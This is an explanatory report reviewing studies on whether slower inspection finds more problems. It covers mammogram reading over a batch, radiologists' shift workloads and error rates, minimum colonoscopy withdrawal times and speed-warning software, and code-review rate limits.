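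Two other large studies examined whether radiologists' performance changed as they read through a batch. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) covered 2.9 million readings of mammograms from 610,104 Norwegian women. *Changes in Reader Performance During Sequential Reading* (Abbey, Bandos and colleagues, 2024) covered 121,652 American tomosynthesis examinations, which show the breast in thin slices and take longer to read.

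| | England | Norway | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions compared | Start and 200th | 10th and 150th | First and after three examinations |
| Reading time | 73.7 to 55.1 seconds (mean) | 35 to 23 seconds (median) | 3.2 to 2.7 minutes (mean, healthy women, over the batch) |
| Flagged for further checks | 4.66% to 3.24% (all women) | 5.4% to 4.3% (false alarms only) | 11.5% to 9.4% (false alarms only) |
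| Detection rate | No significant change | 88.6% to 85.9% | 82.6% to 84.2%, not significant |

In all three countries, radiologists became faster and raised fewer false alarms. The share of cancers they caught fell significantly only in Norway. Between the 10th and the 150th reading in a batch, the number of cancers each radiologist caught fell from 4.0 to 3.7 per 1,000 women.

The English and Norwegian results may differ less than this suggests. Taylor Phillips and colleagues estimated that an expert's odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five more women whose scans she had read, with a plausible range of 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, this compounds to a fall in the odds of about 8 per cent, with a range from a fall of 21 per cent to a rise of 3 per cent. In the Norwegian model, the number of cancers caught fell by 10 per cent between the 10th and the 200th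 reading, and a fall of that size would be consistent with the English data.

Backmann and colleagues estimate that faster reading accounted for 17 per cent of the Norwegian fall. Applied to the drop from 4.0 to 3.7 cancers per 1,000 readings, that share is about one cancer in every 20,000 readings. They compared how much the odds of catching a cancer fell with and without allowing for reading time. Their estimate may be too high, because finding a cancer may itself have lengthened some readings.

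Radiologists may have caught fewer cancers later in a batch partly because fewer of the later women had cancer. Backmann and colleagues had no data on cancers that appeared between screenings, so they could count a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist flagged it. Caught and missed cancers together come to about 4.6 per 1,000 women at the 10th reading and 4.4 at the 150th. Either fewer of the later women had cancer, or both radiologists overlooked more of them, which is possible because they usually read the women's images in the same order. There is some evidence for the first explanation, since radiologists caught almost twice as many cancers per 1,000 women in the first three readings as they did after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues think coworkers sometimes told radiologists which women looked suspicious, and the radiologists read those women's images first. Their model leaves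 out the first three readings, but the rest of the batch would still contain fewer cancers because of this reordering.

Taylor Phillips and colleagues suggest that faster reading did less harm in England because the experts there spent longer on each woman. If they are also right that the multiple-decision model explains the changes over a session, making an expert spend 74 seconds on the 200th woman would not undo the expert's stricter threshold. None of the three studies tested this, because the radiologists set their own pace. By the 200th woman, they had also had plenty of practice that day at seeing what normal breasts looked like, so they may have needed less time.

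Radiologists can also read faster because the task is easier. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammogram reads improve when arranged from low to high breast density*, researchers in the Netherlands sorted mammograms from lowest to highest breast density, and radiologists then read faster and performed slightly better. Someone judging them only by reading time might have wrongly concluded that they had become less careful.

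The English and Norwegian studies led to different advice. Taylor Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts read up to 200 women's mammograms without interruption if they wish, while Backmann and colleagues suggest batches of about 60 or 70. Part of the disagreement is over how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more cancer. In Norway, each radiologist raised 11 fewer false alarms per 1,000 women at the 150th reading than at the 10th, but also caught 0.3 fewer cancers.

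### Starting from the errors

Hospitals can also start with known errors and check how long those readings took. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a study by Stefan Lazic, a radiologist at St George's, a London teaching hospital. He collected 27 CT scans and 30 X-rays in which someone had overlooked an abnormality. He matched each with an error-free scan that the same person had reported earlier, of the same body part, for a similar reason and at a similar time of day. The CT scans with errors had taken an average of 25.8 minutes to read, and the error-free ones 25.0. For X-rays, the figures were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes.

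Neither difference was significant, but the sample was too small to rule out important ones. The CT figures are compatible with misses taking anywhere from 8 minutes less to almost 10 minutes more than correct readings. The recorded reading time also included any interruptions before the person authorised the report.

Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Neuroradiologic Diagnostic Errors*, compared 564 brain and spine scans that contained errors with 1,019 that did not, matched by radiologist and type of examination. The scans with errors took longer to read, 16.3 minutes against 14.8. This difference was significant only after adjustment for other factors, including how many scans the radiologist read that day and whether it was a weekend.

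The scans with errors probably took longer to read because they were harder. Matching scans by type of examination doesn't prevent this, since one brain scan may be completely normal while another of the same type shows the effects of surgery, an old stroke and a new tumour. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology* reports that Ivanovic and colleagues point to both complexity and interruptions. They measured "interpretation time" as the minutes since the radiologist finished her previous report, so a phone call or lunch break between two scans counted as time spent reading the second.

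The same data contain a hint that haste does matter. The radiologists had read more scans on the days when they made errors, an average of 50.0 compared with 45.4, so they may have had less time per scan on those days, even though the scans they got wrong took longer than the rest. Both findings can be true if busy days cause errors and difficult scans take longer to read.

The link between speed and errors also seems to depend on the kind of error. Patel, Stanton and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology*, sorted 254 errors into 190 abnormalities that radiologists had overlooked and 64 that they had seen but misjudged. Radiologists read 6.01 scans an hour on the shifts when they overlooked something and 5.03 on the shifts when they misjudged something, or about 10 and 12 minutes per scan. This fits the idea that more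 time helps people find things more than it helps them judge what they have found.

However, Patel and colleagues had no error-free scans for comparison, so their figures show that the mix of errors differed between fast and slow shifts, but not that fast shifts had more errors in total. The mix of scans may also have differed. Misjudgements were more common with MRI, which involves more images per patient than CT and probably slows radiologists down.

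### Errors on busy shifts

Hospitals can control how many scans a radiologist reads per shift more easily than how long she looks at each one. *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018) used the records of 2.9 million examinations. Radiologists had read an average of 13 examinations an hour on shifts with at least one error, compared with 11 on shifts without one. But a radiologist who reads more examinations has more chances to make an error, even if she is just as accurate on each, so a difference like this would appear even if speed had no effect. Stronger evidence is that, among the shifts with an error, the error rate per examination was also higher when there were more examinations.

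Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, avoided the trap by dividing the errors by the number of scans. They used seven years of records from one American hospital:

| Scans read in the shift | Errors found per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| 19 or fewer | 1.34 |
| 20 to 28 | 1.88 |
| 29 or more | 2.60 |

On shifts with 67 to 90 scans, the rate was 3.03, more than twice the rate on the quietest shifts. (The paper reports an increase of 226 per cent, but its figures give an increase of 126 per cent.) On the few shifts with more than 90 scans, the rate was 2.07. Ivanovic and colleagues conclude that neuroradiologists should read no more than 19 to 26 scans per shift.

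The trend is fairly convincing, but the exact limit is not. The researchers tried many ways of dividing the shifts and kept the ones that separated the error rates most sharply, which tends to exaggerate differences. The gap between the two quietest groups could easily be due to chance. The researchers also did not adjust for shift length, which ranged from 6 to 12 hours, so a high number of scans may reflect a long shift as much as a fast pace. They could not adjust for how complex the scans were either. They suspect that busy shifts contain more simple scans, in which case the true effect of a heavy workload would be larger than they measured.

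### Should there be a limit on radiologists' workload?

These findings matter for a dispute about whether to limit how much radiologists read. Health Imaging's *‘Time has come’ to impose radiology workload, duty limits* reports that Frank Lexa, chief medical officer of the American College of Radiology's leadership institute, wants national rules that cap shifts at 10 hours and set an hourly reading limit for each type of scan, partly because the work has grown so fast. At the Mayo Clinic, the number of images a radiologist had to read each minute rose from 2.9 in 1999 to 16.1 in 2010. *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* reports that on-call work at one hospital quadrupled in 15 years, while the number of staff on call stayed the same.

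According to Ivanovic and colleagues, Britain's Royal College of Radiologists recommended in 2012 that radiologists read up to six CT or MRI scans an hour, or up to two if they are complex. In 2022, the Japanese College of Radiology recommended a maximum of four examinations an hour. The limit Ivanovic and colleagues propose is stricter than either, since 19 to 26 scans in a nine-hour shift is two or three an hour.

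Opponents reply that nobody knows how long a radiologist needs, and they worry about how lawyers would use an official figure. In a malpractice case from 2020, a radiologist had missed bleeding around the brain of a 64-year-old man. The man's lawyers obtained keystroke records showing that the radiologist had spent 6 minutes and 27 seconds on a CT scan of the head and neck. They argued that half a second per image was careless, and the case settled for about two million dollars.

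Time per image is a poor measure of care, even when it is as short as half a second. A computer can divide the same head scan into slices one or five millimetres thick. The thinner slices produce five times as many images, but there's no reason to think that a radiologist should take five times as long to read them. Radiologists also scroll through the slices much as one watches a film, looking for anything that suddenly appears. With a typical American workload, they have about a second per image even if they never take a break. This shows that the radiologist in the lawsuit was not unusual, but it doesn't show that a second per image is enough.

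The opponents also think slowing radiologists down could do harm. A radiologist with time to spare may begin to doubt correct conclusions, and in one study most of the abnormalities that trainees reported late in their search were false alarms. Limits could also leave patients waiting. A department whose radiologists now read 34 scans per shift would need almost 80 per cent more shifts to keep to a limit of 19. Without more radiologists, some scans would go unread, and any abnormalities on them would be missed.

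In the one experiment that doubled radiologists' speed, they missed more. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* describes a literature review by Lawrence Muroff and Leonard Berlin, who conclude that many things influence a radiologist's accuracy but that "the speed of interpretation is not one of them". The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Fast radiologists may well be as accurate as slow ones, because some of them are fast through skill, but that is little evidence of how accurate the same radiologist would be if a hospital gave them twice as many scans.

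Critics say any limit would be arbitrary, and supporters reasonably reply that having no limit is also a choice. If the link in Ivanovic and colleagues' data is causal, keeping every shift to 19 scans would cut errors by 43 per cent, from 2.36 to 1.34 per 1,000. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning lighter and heavier shifts and having someone check a sample of scans from each without knowing which kind of shift they came from. Lexa himself wants the limits to be based on data, so the two sides disagree more about what to do until they have the evidence than about what evidence they need.

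A limit on workload gives a radiologist more time and, unlike a minimum time for each scan, lets her decide how to divide it. She can still pass a normal X-ray in ten seconds and use the time saved on a difficult CT scan. That freedom is worth keeping if the benefit of extra time depends on how hard the scan is.

Any limit also needs a unit of work, and the number of scans is a crude one. *Guidelines and recommendations for radiologist staffing, education and training*, which covers the European Union, notes that hospitals measure workload in very different ways and that no standard exists.

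AI may make the count even less meaningful. In 2021, *Workload of diagnostic radiologists in the foreseeable future* judged that the AI in more than 86 per cent of the studies it examined would add to radiologists' work, mostly through extra processing and interpretation. But according to *Radiologist burnout*, researchers have proposed that AI take over the normal screening examinations. Radiologists would then read fewer examinations, a larger share of them difficult, and have less chance to refresh their memory of what a normal one looks like. Their average reading time would probably rise even if they read each examination as before.

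## Does a required minimum inspection time find more? The evidence from colonoscopy

Radiologists in an experiment missed more when they had to hurry, but that doesn't show that slowing doctors down would help. Colonoscopy offers better evidence because researchers first observed how long doctors spent inspecting, hospitals then set minimum times, and experimenters later assigned times at random.

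In a colonoscopy, a doctor pushes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the bowel wall while pulling the tube back out. The doctor looks for polyps, which are growths on the wall, and especially for adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer. She removes the polyps she finds, and a laboratory determines which were adenomas. The *withdrawal time* is the time she spends pulling the tube out. It includes washing the bowel and removing polyps as well as searching for them, as *Inspection time during colonoscopy withdrawal* (2025) points out.

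The usual measure of a doctor's success is her adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom she finds at least one adenoma. This isn't the share of adenomas that she finds, since many patients have none and some have several. To avoid confusing the two, this report calls the detection rate *yield*. A yield of 30 per cent means that she found at least one adenoma in 30 of every 100 patients. Yield seems to matter for patients' health. *Endoscopy Unit Level Interventions to Improve Adenoma Detection Rate* (Arora, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 314,872 colonoscopies in which each extra percentage point of yield was associated with a 3 per cent lower risk of bowel cancer after the examination.

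### Slower doctors find more

*Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy* (Barclay and colleagues, 2006) compared 12 doctors in one American practice who screened 2,053 people. Each doctor had performed at least 3,000 colonoscopies, according to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research. But their withdrawal times when they removed no polyps ranged from 3.1 to 16.8 minutes, and their detection rates ranged from 9.4 to 32.7 per cent. Doctors who averaged six minutes or more found growths, mostly adenomas, in 28.3 per cent of patients, while the faster doctors found them in 11.8 per cent.

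Khader, Artoul and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*, analysed 31,780 colonoscopies performed in Israel in 2025. The yield was 9.3 per cent in examinations shorter than six minutes and 37.6 per cent in those longer than ten. But removing an adenoma takes time, so finding one makes an examination longer, just as writing up an error lengthens a review. Comparing doctors' averages instead of single examinations avoids this problem. When Khader and colleagues timed each doctor only in examinations where the doctor found and removed nothing, each extra minute of average inspection time was associated with a yield about 1.5 percentage points higher.

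Even this comparison can't show that time causes the difference, since careful doctors may both take longer and find more. Another commentary in NEJM Journal Watch raised the possibility that long withdrawal times were "simply markers for more-thorough mucosal examinations".

### What happened when hospitals set a minimum

Sawhney and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time*, followed an institution that asked all 42 of its doctors to spend at least seven minutes withdrawing the colonoscope. Nurses recorded the times, and the institution told doctors how often they complied. Among examinations without treatment, the share that met the minimum rose from 65 per cent to almost 100. But over 23,910 colonoscopies, the number of polyps found per examination did not rise from its starting level of 0.48. Counted separately, small, medium and large polyps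 did not increase significantly either.

In Barclay's practice, the fast doctors' yield was 42 per cent of the slow doctors'. If the short examinations at Sawhney's institution had been equally poor, and lengthening them had fixed the problem, the figure there should have risen from 0.48 to about 0.60. An increase that large would have been hard to miss in so many examinations.

Another hospital adopted a six-minute minimum in January 2008. Its doctors found polyps in 46.6 per cent of patients before the rule and 48.2 per cent afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the same records, they found polyps in 20.9 per cent of examinations shorter than six minutes and 48.3 per cent of longer ones, and the researchers concluded that six minutes should be mandatory. But if those two rates applied before the rule, only about 6 per cent of examinations were short then. Even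 if doctors had found polyps in those examinations as often as in the longer ones, the overall rate would have risen by less than two percentage points.

*Effect of simply recording colonoscopy withdrawal time* (2010) describes a hospital that began to record withdrawal times without setting a new minimum. The share of patients found to have a polyp rose from 37.7 to 41.2 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the researchers think the extra polyps were mostly harmless. Once recording had begun, the doctors took an unhurried average of 11 minutes in screening examinations that found nothing.

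Two other attempts were much more successful. Barclay and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of a time-dependent colonoscopic withdrawal protocol on adenoma detection*, combined an eight-minute minimum with techniques for inspecting the bowel carefully. Compared with their 2006 results, they reported that the share of patients found to have a growth rose from 23.5 to 34.7 per cent. The number of advanced growths found, the most worrying kind, rose from 0.055 to 0.080 per patient.

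Because the time and the technique changed together, the study can't show how much each contributed. Barclay credited the time, telling HealthDay that "with that simple step" all the practice's doctors had found many more polyps. The results partly support this. Although both groups were supposed to use the new techniques, doctors who still averaged less than eight minutes found growths in 23.3 per cent of patients, compared with 37.8 per cent for those who averaged eight or more. But the doctors who kept to the time may also have taken the techniques more seriously.

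In *Monitoring colonoscopy withdrawal time significantly improves the adenoma detection rate* (Vavricka, Sulz and colleagues, 2016), nurses in a Swiss hospital secretly timed seven experienced doctors with a stopwatch for four and a half months. The doctors then learned they were being timed, and the timing continued for another four and a half months. The study taught them no technique. In examinations without treatment, the median withdrawal time rose from 4.5 to 7.3 minutes, and the share that took less than six minutes fell from 85 to 13 per cent. The adenoma detection rate rose from 21.4 to 36.0 per cent. The second period had fewer men, who have more adenomas than women, so a difference in the patients' sex can't explain the increase. However, doctors who know they are being watched may look more carefully as well as for longer.

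| What changed | Times at the outset | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-minute minimum | 65% of examinations already met it | 0.48 polyps per examination | No significant increase |
| Six-minute minimum | About 94% probably met it | Polyps in 46.6% of patients | 48.2% |
| Recording only | Probably long (11 minutes once recording began) | Polyps in 37.7% of patients | 41.2% |
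| Eight-minute minimum with careful technique | Average of 6.3 minutes | Growths in 23.5% of patients | 34.7% |
| Doctors learn that nurses are timing them | Median of 4.5 minutes | Adenomas in 21.4% of patients | 36.0% |

The two large gains came where many examinations had been much shorter than the new standard. Arora and colleagues pooled studies of measures that hospitals had taken to raise yields. Monitoring withdrawal time multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 1.35, but the plausible range was 0.93 to 1.96, so the effect was not statistically significant. Giving doctors report cards on their performance multiplied the odds by 1.28, and having a second person watch the screen multiplied them by 1.25. Both of these effects were significant. Monitoring may still work as well as the other two measures, since its estimated effect is the largest of the three. That estimate is also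 the least certain, as one would expect if timing doctors helps in some hospitals and not in others.

### Assigning the time at random

Three randomised trials tested the effect of time more directly. In the first, published in 2017, four expert doctors took either three or six minutes to withdraw the colonoscope, then examined every patient's bowel again for six minutes. According to the protocol on Veeva, a site that lists clinical trials, the doctors divided the bowel into three segments and spent an equal time on each. Because they removed every polyp they found, any adenoma they found on the second look was one they had missed on the first.

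*Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate* (2020) reports a trial in which doctors took six or nine minutes and used a timer to adjust their speed. *The Hospitalist*, a medical magazine, describes a later trial by the same Chinese group, in which 15 doctors examined each patient twice, once for six minutes and once for nine, in either order.

| | Three or six minutes | Six or nine minutes | Six or nine minutes, with a second look |
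|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 1,027 | 733 |
| Yield, shorter and longer time | 39.2% and 40.6% | 27.1% and 36.6% | 33.5% and 42.3% |
| Adenomas missed on the first look | 48.0% and 22.9% | Not measured | 36.6% and 14.5% |

In the smallest trial, doctors who took three minutes missed twice as large a share of the adenomas as those who took six, yet the yield was almost the same. A patient counts toward the yield once the doctor finds one adenoma, so missing others in that patient doesn't change it. Doctors found an average of 0.55 adenomas per patient in three minutes and 0.80 in six. With only about 100 patients per group, the trial was also too small to detect a moderate difference in yield.

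The search curve described earlier, in which the chance of finding a recognisable error stays the same from one moment to the next, fits these results surprisingly well. If doctors need an average of five minutes to find an adenoma that they are able to recognise, those who look for six minutes and then another six should miss 23 per cent on the first look, as they did. The same curve predicts that those who start with three minutes should miss 46 per cent, close to the actual 48. It implies the following returns to time:

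| Minutes of inspection | Share of recognisable adenomas found (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 45 |
| 6 | 70 |
| 9 | 83 |
| 12 | 91 |

The trial's miss rates are probably too low. The same doctor did both inspections, so adenomas that she wouldn't recognise however long she looked weren't counted.

The curve fits the 733-patient trial less well. It predicts that doctors would miss 26 per cent of adenomas in six minutes and 12 per cent in nine. They missed more than predicted at both speeds, especially at six minutes. The trial's design also slightly exaggerates the difference between the two speeds. Patients whose first look lasted six minutes had a nine-minute second look, which would reveal more of the missed adenomas than the six-minute second look in the other group.

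More time can also produce more false alarms, which in colonoscopy means removing harmless polyps. In the trial with 1,027 patients, longer inspection raised the number of polyps found per patient from 0.9 to 1.1 and the number of adenomas from 0.4 to 0.5. Adenomas made up slightly under half of the polyps at either speed, so the extra time doesn't seem to have made doctors less discriminating. At three extra minutes per patient, doctors spent about half an hour more on inspection for each additional patient found to have an adenoma.

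The doctors in these trials knew their assigned inspection time, so some may have tried harder when they had longer. Even so, the trials are good evidence that doctors find more in six minutes than they would in three, and that many find still more in nine.

### Why a rule can fail when a trial succeeds

In the trials, every doctor worked at two clearly different speeds, whereas a rule affects only examinations that would otherwise have been too short, and may lengthen them only a little. If the short examinations in Sawhney's institution had lasted about six minutes and the rule raised them to seven, the curve above implies that doctors would have found 75 per cent of recognisable adenomas in those examinations instead of 70. Only about a third of the examinations were short, so if other polyps follow the same curve, the overall figure would have risen from 0.48 to about 0.49 polyps per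 examination. Even a study of almost 24,000 colonoscopies could have missed a change that small.

Doctors can also treat a minimum as a target. *Automatic Quality Control System and Adenoma Detection Rates During Routine Colonoscopy* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which doctors who worked without special software averaged 6.46 minutes, with a standard deviation of 0.97. Barclay's doctors averaged almost the same, 6.3 minutes, but with a standard deviation of 3.9. The two groups worked in different countries, so the six-minute standard may not explain the difference. But if a standard leads slow doctors to stop at six and a half minutes, that could offset some of the benefit of slowing down the fast ones.

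How doctors spend the added time also matters. In the trials, they spread it over the bowel, either by timing each segment or by using a timer to control their speed. A rule that sets only the total time lets a doctor hurry through the first half of the withdrawal and linger near the exit, where she has already looked. Yet time seems most valuable in the first part. In the trial with 1,027 patients, three more minutes raised the yield in the part of the bowel farthest from the exit from 11.9 to 21.4 per cent, a gain as large as the one for the whole bowel. A researcher quoted by MDedge says colonoscopy protects only 40 to 60 per cent of patients on that side, compared with up to 80 per cent on the other.

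Many doctors have concluded that a rule about time needs to come with a method. According to a commentary on the Swiss study in NEJM Journal Watch, withdrawal time had shown limited impact as the only measure of quality, and presumably better technique had to accompany it. The Swiss results suggest that technique isn't always what's missing. Doctors who normally take four and a half minutes may already know how to inspect a bowel properly but not give themselves time to do it. Doctors who already take seven or eight minutes may benefit more from learning where to look than from another minute.

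### Software that warns doctors to slow down

Software can now analyse the camera's images during withdrawal and warn a doctor when she is moving too fast. Unlike a rule about total time, the warning shows her where to slow down. *Computer-aided quality assurance versus standard colonoscopy* (Cold, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) combined six randomised trials with 5,687 colonoscopies. Five of the trials used speed warnings, and the sixth gave doctors feedback on their movements after each examination. Doctors found an adenoma in 34.7 per cent of patients with the software and 26.5 per cent without it, and the software lengthened the withdrawal by only 0.64 minutes on average. That is about eight extra minutes for each additional patient found to have an adenoma, compared with half an hour in the trial that lengthened inspection from six minutes to nine.

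Cold and colleagues suggest that doctors used their time better, and warn that a longer withdrawal without such help may "merely extend a mediocre inspection". A doctor can miss an adenoma because it never appears on the screen, because stool or fluid covers it, or because she sees it but doesn't recognise it. Moving steadily should help most with adenomas that never appear on the screen.

In some of these trials, however, the groups differed in more than speed warnings. In one of the six, by Liu and colleagues, the software also alerted doctors when the bowel needed cleaning and drew boxes around possible polyps. The yield rose from 22.6 to 32.7 per cent, while the withdrawal time, excluding treatment, rose by only 0.32 minutes. On the search curve, that much extra time would increase the number of adenomas found by about 2 per cent. The number actually rose from 0.48 to 0.86 per patient,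 so something other than time must account for nearly all of the increase.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for the warnings themselves in *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, which describes a trial of software called ENDOANGEL. The software warned doctors who withdrew too fast. When the tube slipped, the software displayed the last images from before the slip until the doctor had returned to the same place. The odds of finding an adenoma more than doubled, with no significant difference in withdrawal time. Cold and colleagues also report that the three software systems in their analysis had similar effects on yield. But five of the six trials they analyzed took place in China, where yields were low to begin with, and doctors inevitably knew when the software was on.

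There was no such gain at a large academic centre where doctors already withdrew the colonoscope slowly. After the centre introduced a speed monitor in 2021, the average withdrawal time barely changed, from nine minutes and seven seconds to nine minutes and nine seconds. The yield was 45.2 per cent before and 45.8 per cent after, though with 166 patients in each period, the comparison could have missed a change of several points.

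Guiding where doctors look can raise the adenoma detection rate without adding much time. *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, published by the American Gastroenterological Association, describes a randomised trial with 400 patients in Japan. An eye tracker played a high tone when the doctor looked towards the edges of the screen and a low warning tone when they didn't. The detection rate was 53.3 per cent with this guidance and 39.2 per cent without it. Inspection took 8.4 minutes with guidance and 8.0 minutes without, which was not a significant difference. The guidance helped only doctors who had rarely looked at the edges before, and it did not increase the number of advanced adenomas they found.

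Software may also measure inspection time more usefully than total withdrawal time does. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that excludes moments when the camera shows no usable view of the bowel. Each extra minute of the remaining time was associated with 49 per cent higher odds of finding an adenoma, compared with 14 per cent for each extra minute of total withdrawal time in the Israeli records. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the patients and doctors differed, but one would expect a gap in this direction if minutes without a usable view don't help doctors find adenomas.

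### Where extra minutes stop helping

In 2024, two American medical societies raised their recommended average inspection time from six minutes to eight. Of the 107 doctors whose averages Khader and colleagues could calculate, 64 met the old standard and 20 met the new one. Whether the other 87 should slow down depends on the point at which extra time stops helping doctors find more, and the studies differ on where that is.

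Khader and colleagues divided examinations into four groups, according to how long the doctor usually took when she found nothing:

| Doctor's average inspection time (minutes) | Yield (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 3.6 | 14.2 |
| 5.6 | 20.9 |
| 6.9 | 23.0 |
| 8.6 | 22.1 |

The yield rises steeply up to about five and a half minutes and levels off at around seven. Becker's ASC, an outpatient surgery business publication, reports that yields in New Hampshire were highest among doctors whose median withdrawal time was nine minutes. In another set of 1,142 patients, the yield kept rising until 13 minutes, not counting time spent cleaning the bowel and removing polyps.

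The Israeli figures seem to conflict with the trials, in which going from six minutes to nine raised the yield by about nine points. But Khader and colleagues compared different doctors, so differences in skill may have hidden some of the benefit of taking longer. The trials changed how long doctors took, so they are the better guide for deciding whether to make doctors slow down. They don't show what happens after nine minutes, but the search curve suggests that three more minutes would add about half as much as the previous three.

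### Do less experienced doctors gain more?

In the trial with 1,027 patients, less experienced doctors had a yield of 23.5 per cent when they took six minutes and 36.8 per cent when they took nine. They gained 13.3 points, compared with 9.5 for all the doctors together, so the more experienced doctors must have gained less. At nine minutes, the less experienced doctors did as well as the whole group. Zhang and colleagues similarly report that the best doctors achieve high yields quickly, while weaker ones need 11 to 14 minutes.

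Evidence from doctors grouped by their past yields is less clear. In the 733-patient trial, doctors with yields of at least 25 per cent in their normal work had a yield of 34.8 per cent at six minutes and 41.0 per cent at nine. This gain of 6.2 points was somewhat smaller than the average gain of 8.8, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The software tested by Liu and colleagues raised yields by about ten points both for doctors who usually found few adenomas and for those who found a moderate number, though little of that gain came from longer inspection.

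Beginners may gain more from extra time, since they probably take longer to recognise what they see and are less sure where to look first. But an experienced doctor can still have a low yield, and one who rushes may gain as much as a novice. Ziad Gellad, a gastroenterologist at Duke University who did not take part in the 733-patient trial, told The Hospitalist that withdrawal times are useful for helping doctors whose results fall short, but that "timing the withdrawal should not be a goal in and of itself". A hospital that followed this advice would first look at how many adenomas each doctor finds, then ask those with low yields and short times to slow down.

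## Does slower code review find more defects?

Software companies were limiting reviewers' speed long before hospitals set minimum times for colonoscopy. Before a programmer's change is added to the shared code, a colleague usually reviews it. The reviewer looks for errors (defects), comments on particular lines, and approves the change or asks for corrections. The *review rate* is the amount of code the reviewer covers in a given time, usually measured in lines per hour.

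In 1976 Michael Fagan, an engineer at IBM, described a formal method of code review. In a Fagan inspection, several reviewers study the code separately, then meet. One paraphrases the code aloud, a few lines at a time, while the others raise problems. The author then repairs the defects. Most reviewers now work alone in a web tool and fit reviews around their other tasks. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, note that this lighter process has no compulsory meetings or checklists to maintain a basic standard.

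### Where the speed limits come from

Programmers often hear that they should review 200 to 400 lines of code an hour. The 200 goes back to Fagan's rules, which Paulk lists in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (2005). The Personal Software Process, a training course in which programmers record and analyse their own work, also uses 200 as its ceiling. The 400 comes from a study at Cisco, which AgileConnection summarises in *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*.

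| Activity | Recommended limit |
|---|---|
| Reading alone before a Fagan inspection | About 100 lines an hour, at most 200 |
| Fagan inspection meeting | About 125 lines an hour, at most 250 |
| Reviewing one's own code in the course | At most 200 lines an hour |
| Reviewing at Cisco, speed | At most 300 to 500 lines an hour |
| Reviewing at Cisco, amount in one review | At most 200 to 400 lines |

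In the Cisco study, 200 to 400 lines was a limit on the size of a review, not its speed. People probably confuse the two because the study also recommends finishing within about an hour. A 300-line change takes three hours at Fagan's preferred reading pace and 36 minutes at Cisco's upper speed limit.

### Programmers who reviewed their own code

The most direct evidence for the limit of 200 lines an hour comes from *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009). They analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) that developers had written for the Personal Software Process course. Developers who reviewed at 200 lines an hour or slower found nearly two-thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code.

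Kemerer and Paulk tried to rule out other explanations in two ways, and review rate still mattered. They used regression to compare reviews at different speeds while allowing for the developer's ability and other features of the work. They also used mixed models, which give each developer a separate baseline, so that a few people who are both slow and good at finding defects can't create the whole effect.

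Paulk's dissertation, which used similar data from the same course, shows how much better the slow reviews were at finding defects. The ranges in the table depend on whether the analysis includes a few unusual reviews.

| | Detection rate, faster than 200 lines an hour | Detection rate, 200 or slower |
|---|---|---|
| Designs, programs in C | 48% | 67% |
| Designs, programs in C++ | 50% | 57–60% (not significant) |
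| Code, programs in C | 42% | 52–53% |
| Code, programs in C++ | 44% | 53–55% |

The slow code reviews caught about ten percentage points more of the known defects than the fast ones. This is a useful gain, but speed is a poor predictor of how many defects any one review will catch. Whether a code review was fast or slow accounted for only 2 or 3 per cent of the variation in detection rates. Many reviews caught all of the known defects or none, probably because a short program may contain only a few.

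Nor is there anything special about 200 lines an hour. Paulk found no speed at which results suddenly improved. His regression for code reviews has the form

detection rate = β₀ + β₁ × ability + β₂ × program size + β₃ × coding time + β₄ × review time

where coding time and review time are in hours per 1,000 lines. He estimated β₄ at 0.02 to 0.04, so each extra hour per 1,000 lines went with a detection rate 2 to 4 points higher. Slowing from 400 lines an hour to 200 adds two and a half hours per 1,000 lines, which would be worth 5 to 10 points. Slowing again to 100 adds five hours and would be worth 10 to 20. These figures assume that every hour helps equally, which can't go on indefinitely, and the gains may already be shrinking at 100 lines an hour.

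These developers were reviewing their own work in a training course, which matters a lot because an author already knows what each line is for. She can read it faster than a colleague could, but she may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the defect. The developers also reviewed their code before compiling it (translating it into a form the computer can run). A compiler catches many slips, such as a missing bracket, within seconds. Some of the defects that slow reviewers found are therefore rare in reviews today, because software has usually compiled and tested a change before a person reads it.

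The developers also chose their own speed. Mixed models adjust for lasting differences between developers, but not for whatever made one developer slow down on a particular program. The course counts defects as removed during the review, so the recorded review time probably includes fixing them. If so, finding more defects would have made a review slower.

Paulk also had data from two industrial projects, which gave conflicting results. In a pilot project with five programmers and 15 modules, slower checking was associated with a higher detection rate in three of the four kinds of check. In a long-running project with very strict quality control, 131 inspections kept to a limit of 250 lines an hour and found 61 per cent of the known defects, while 31 faster ones found 72 per cent. This difference could be due to chance, but the figures make it unlikely that slowness helped as much as it did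 in the course, unless the slow inspections covered harder code.

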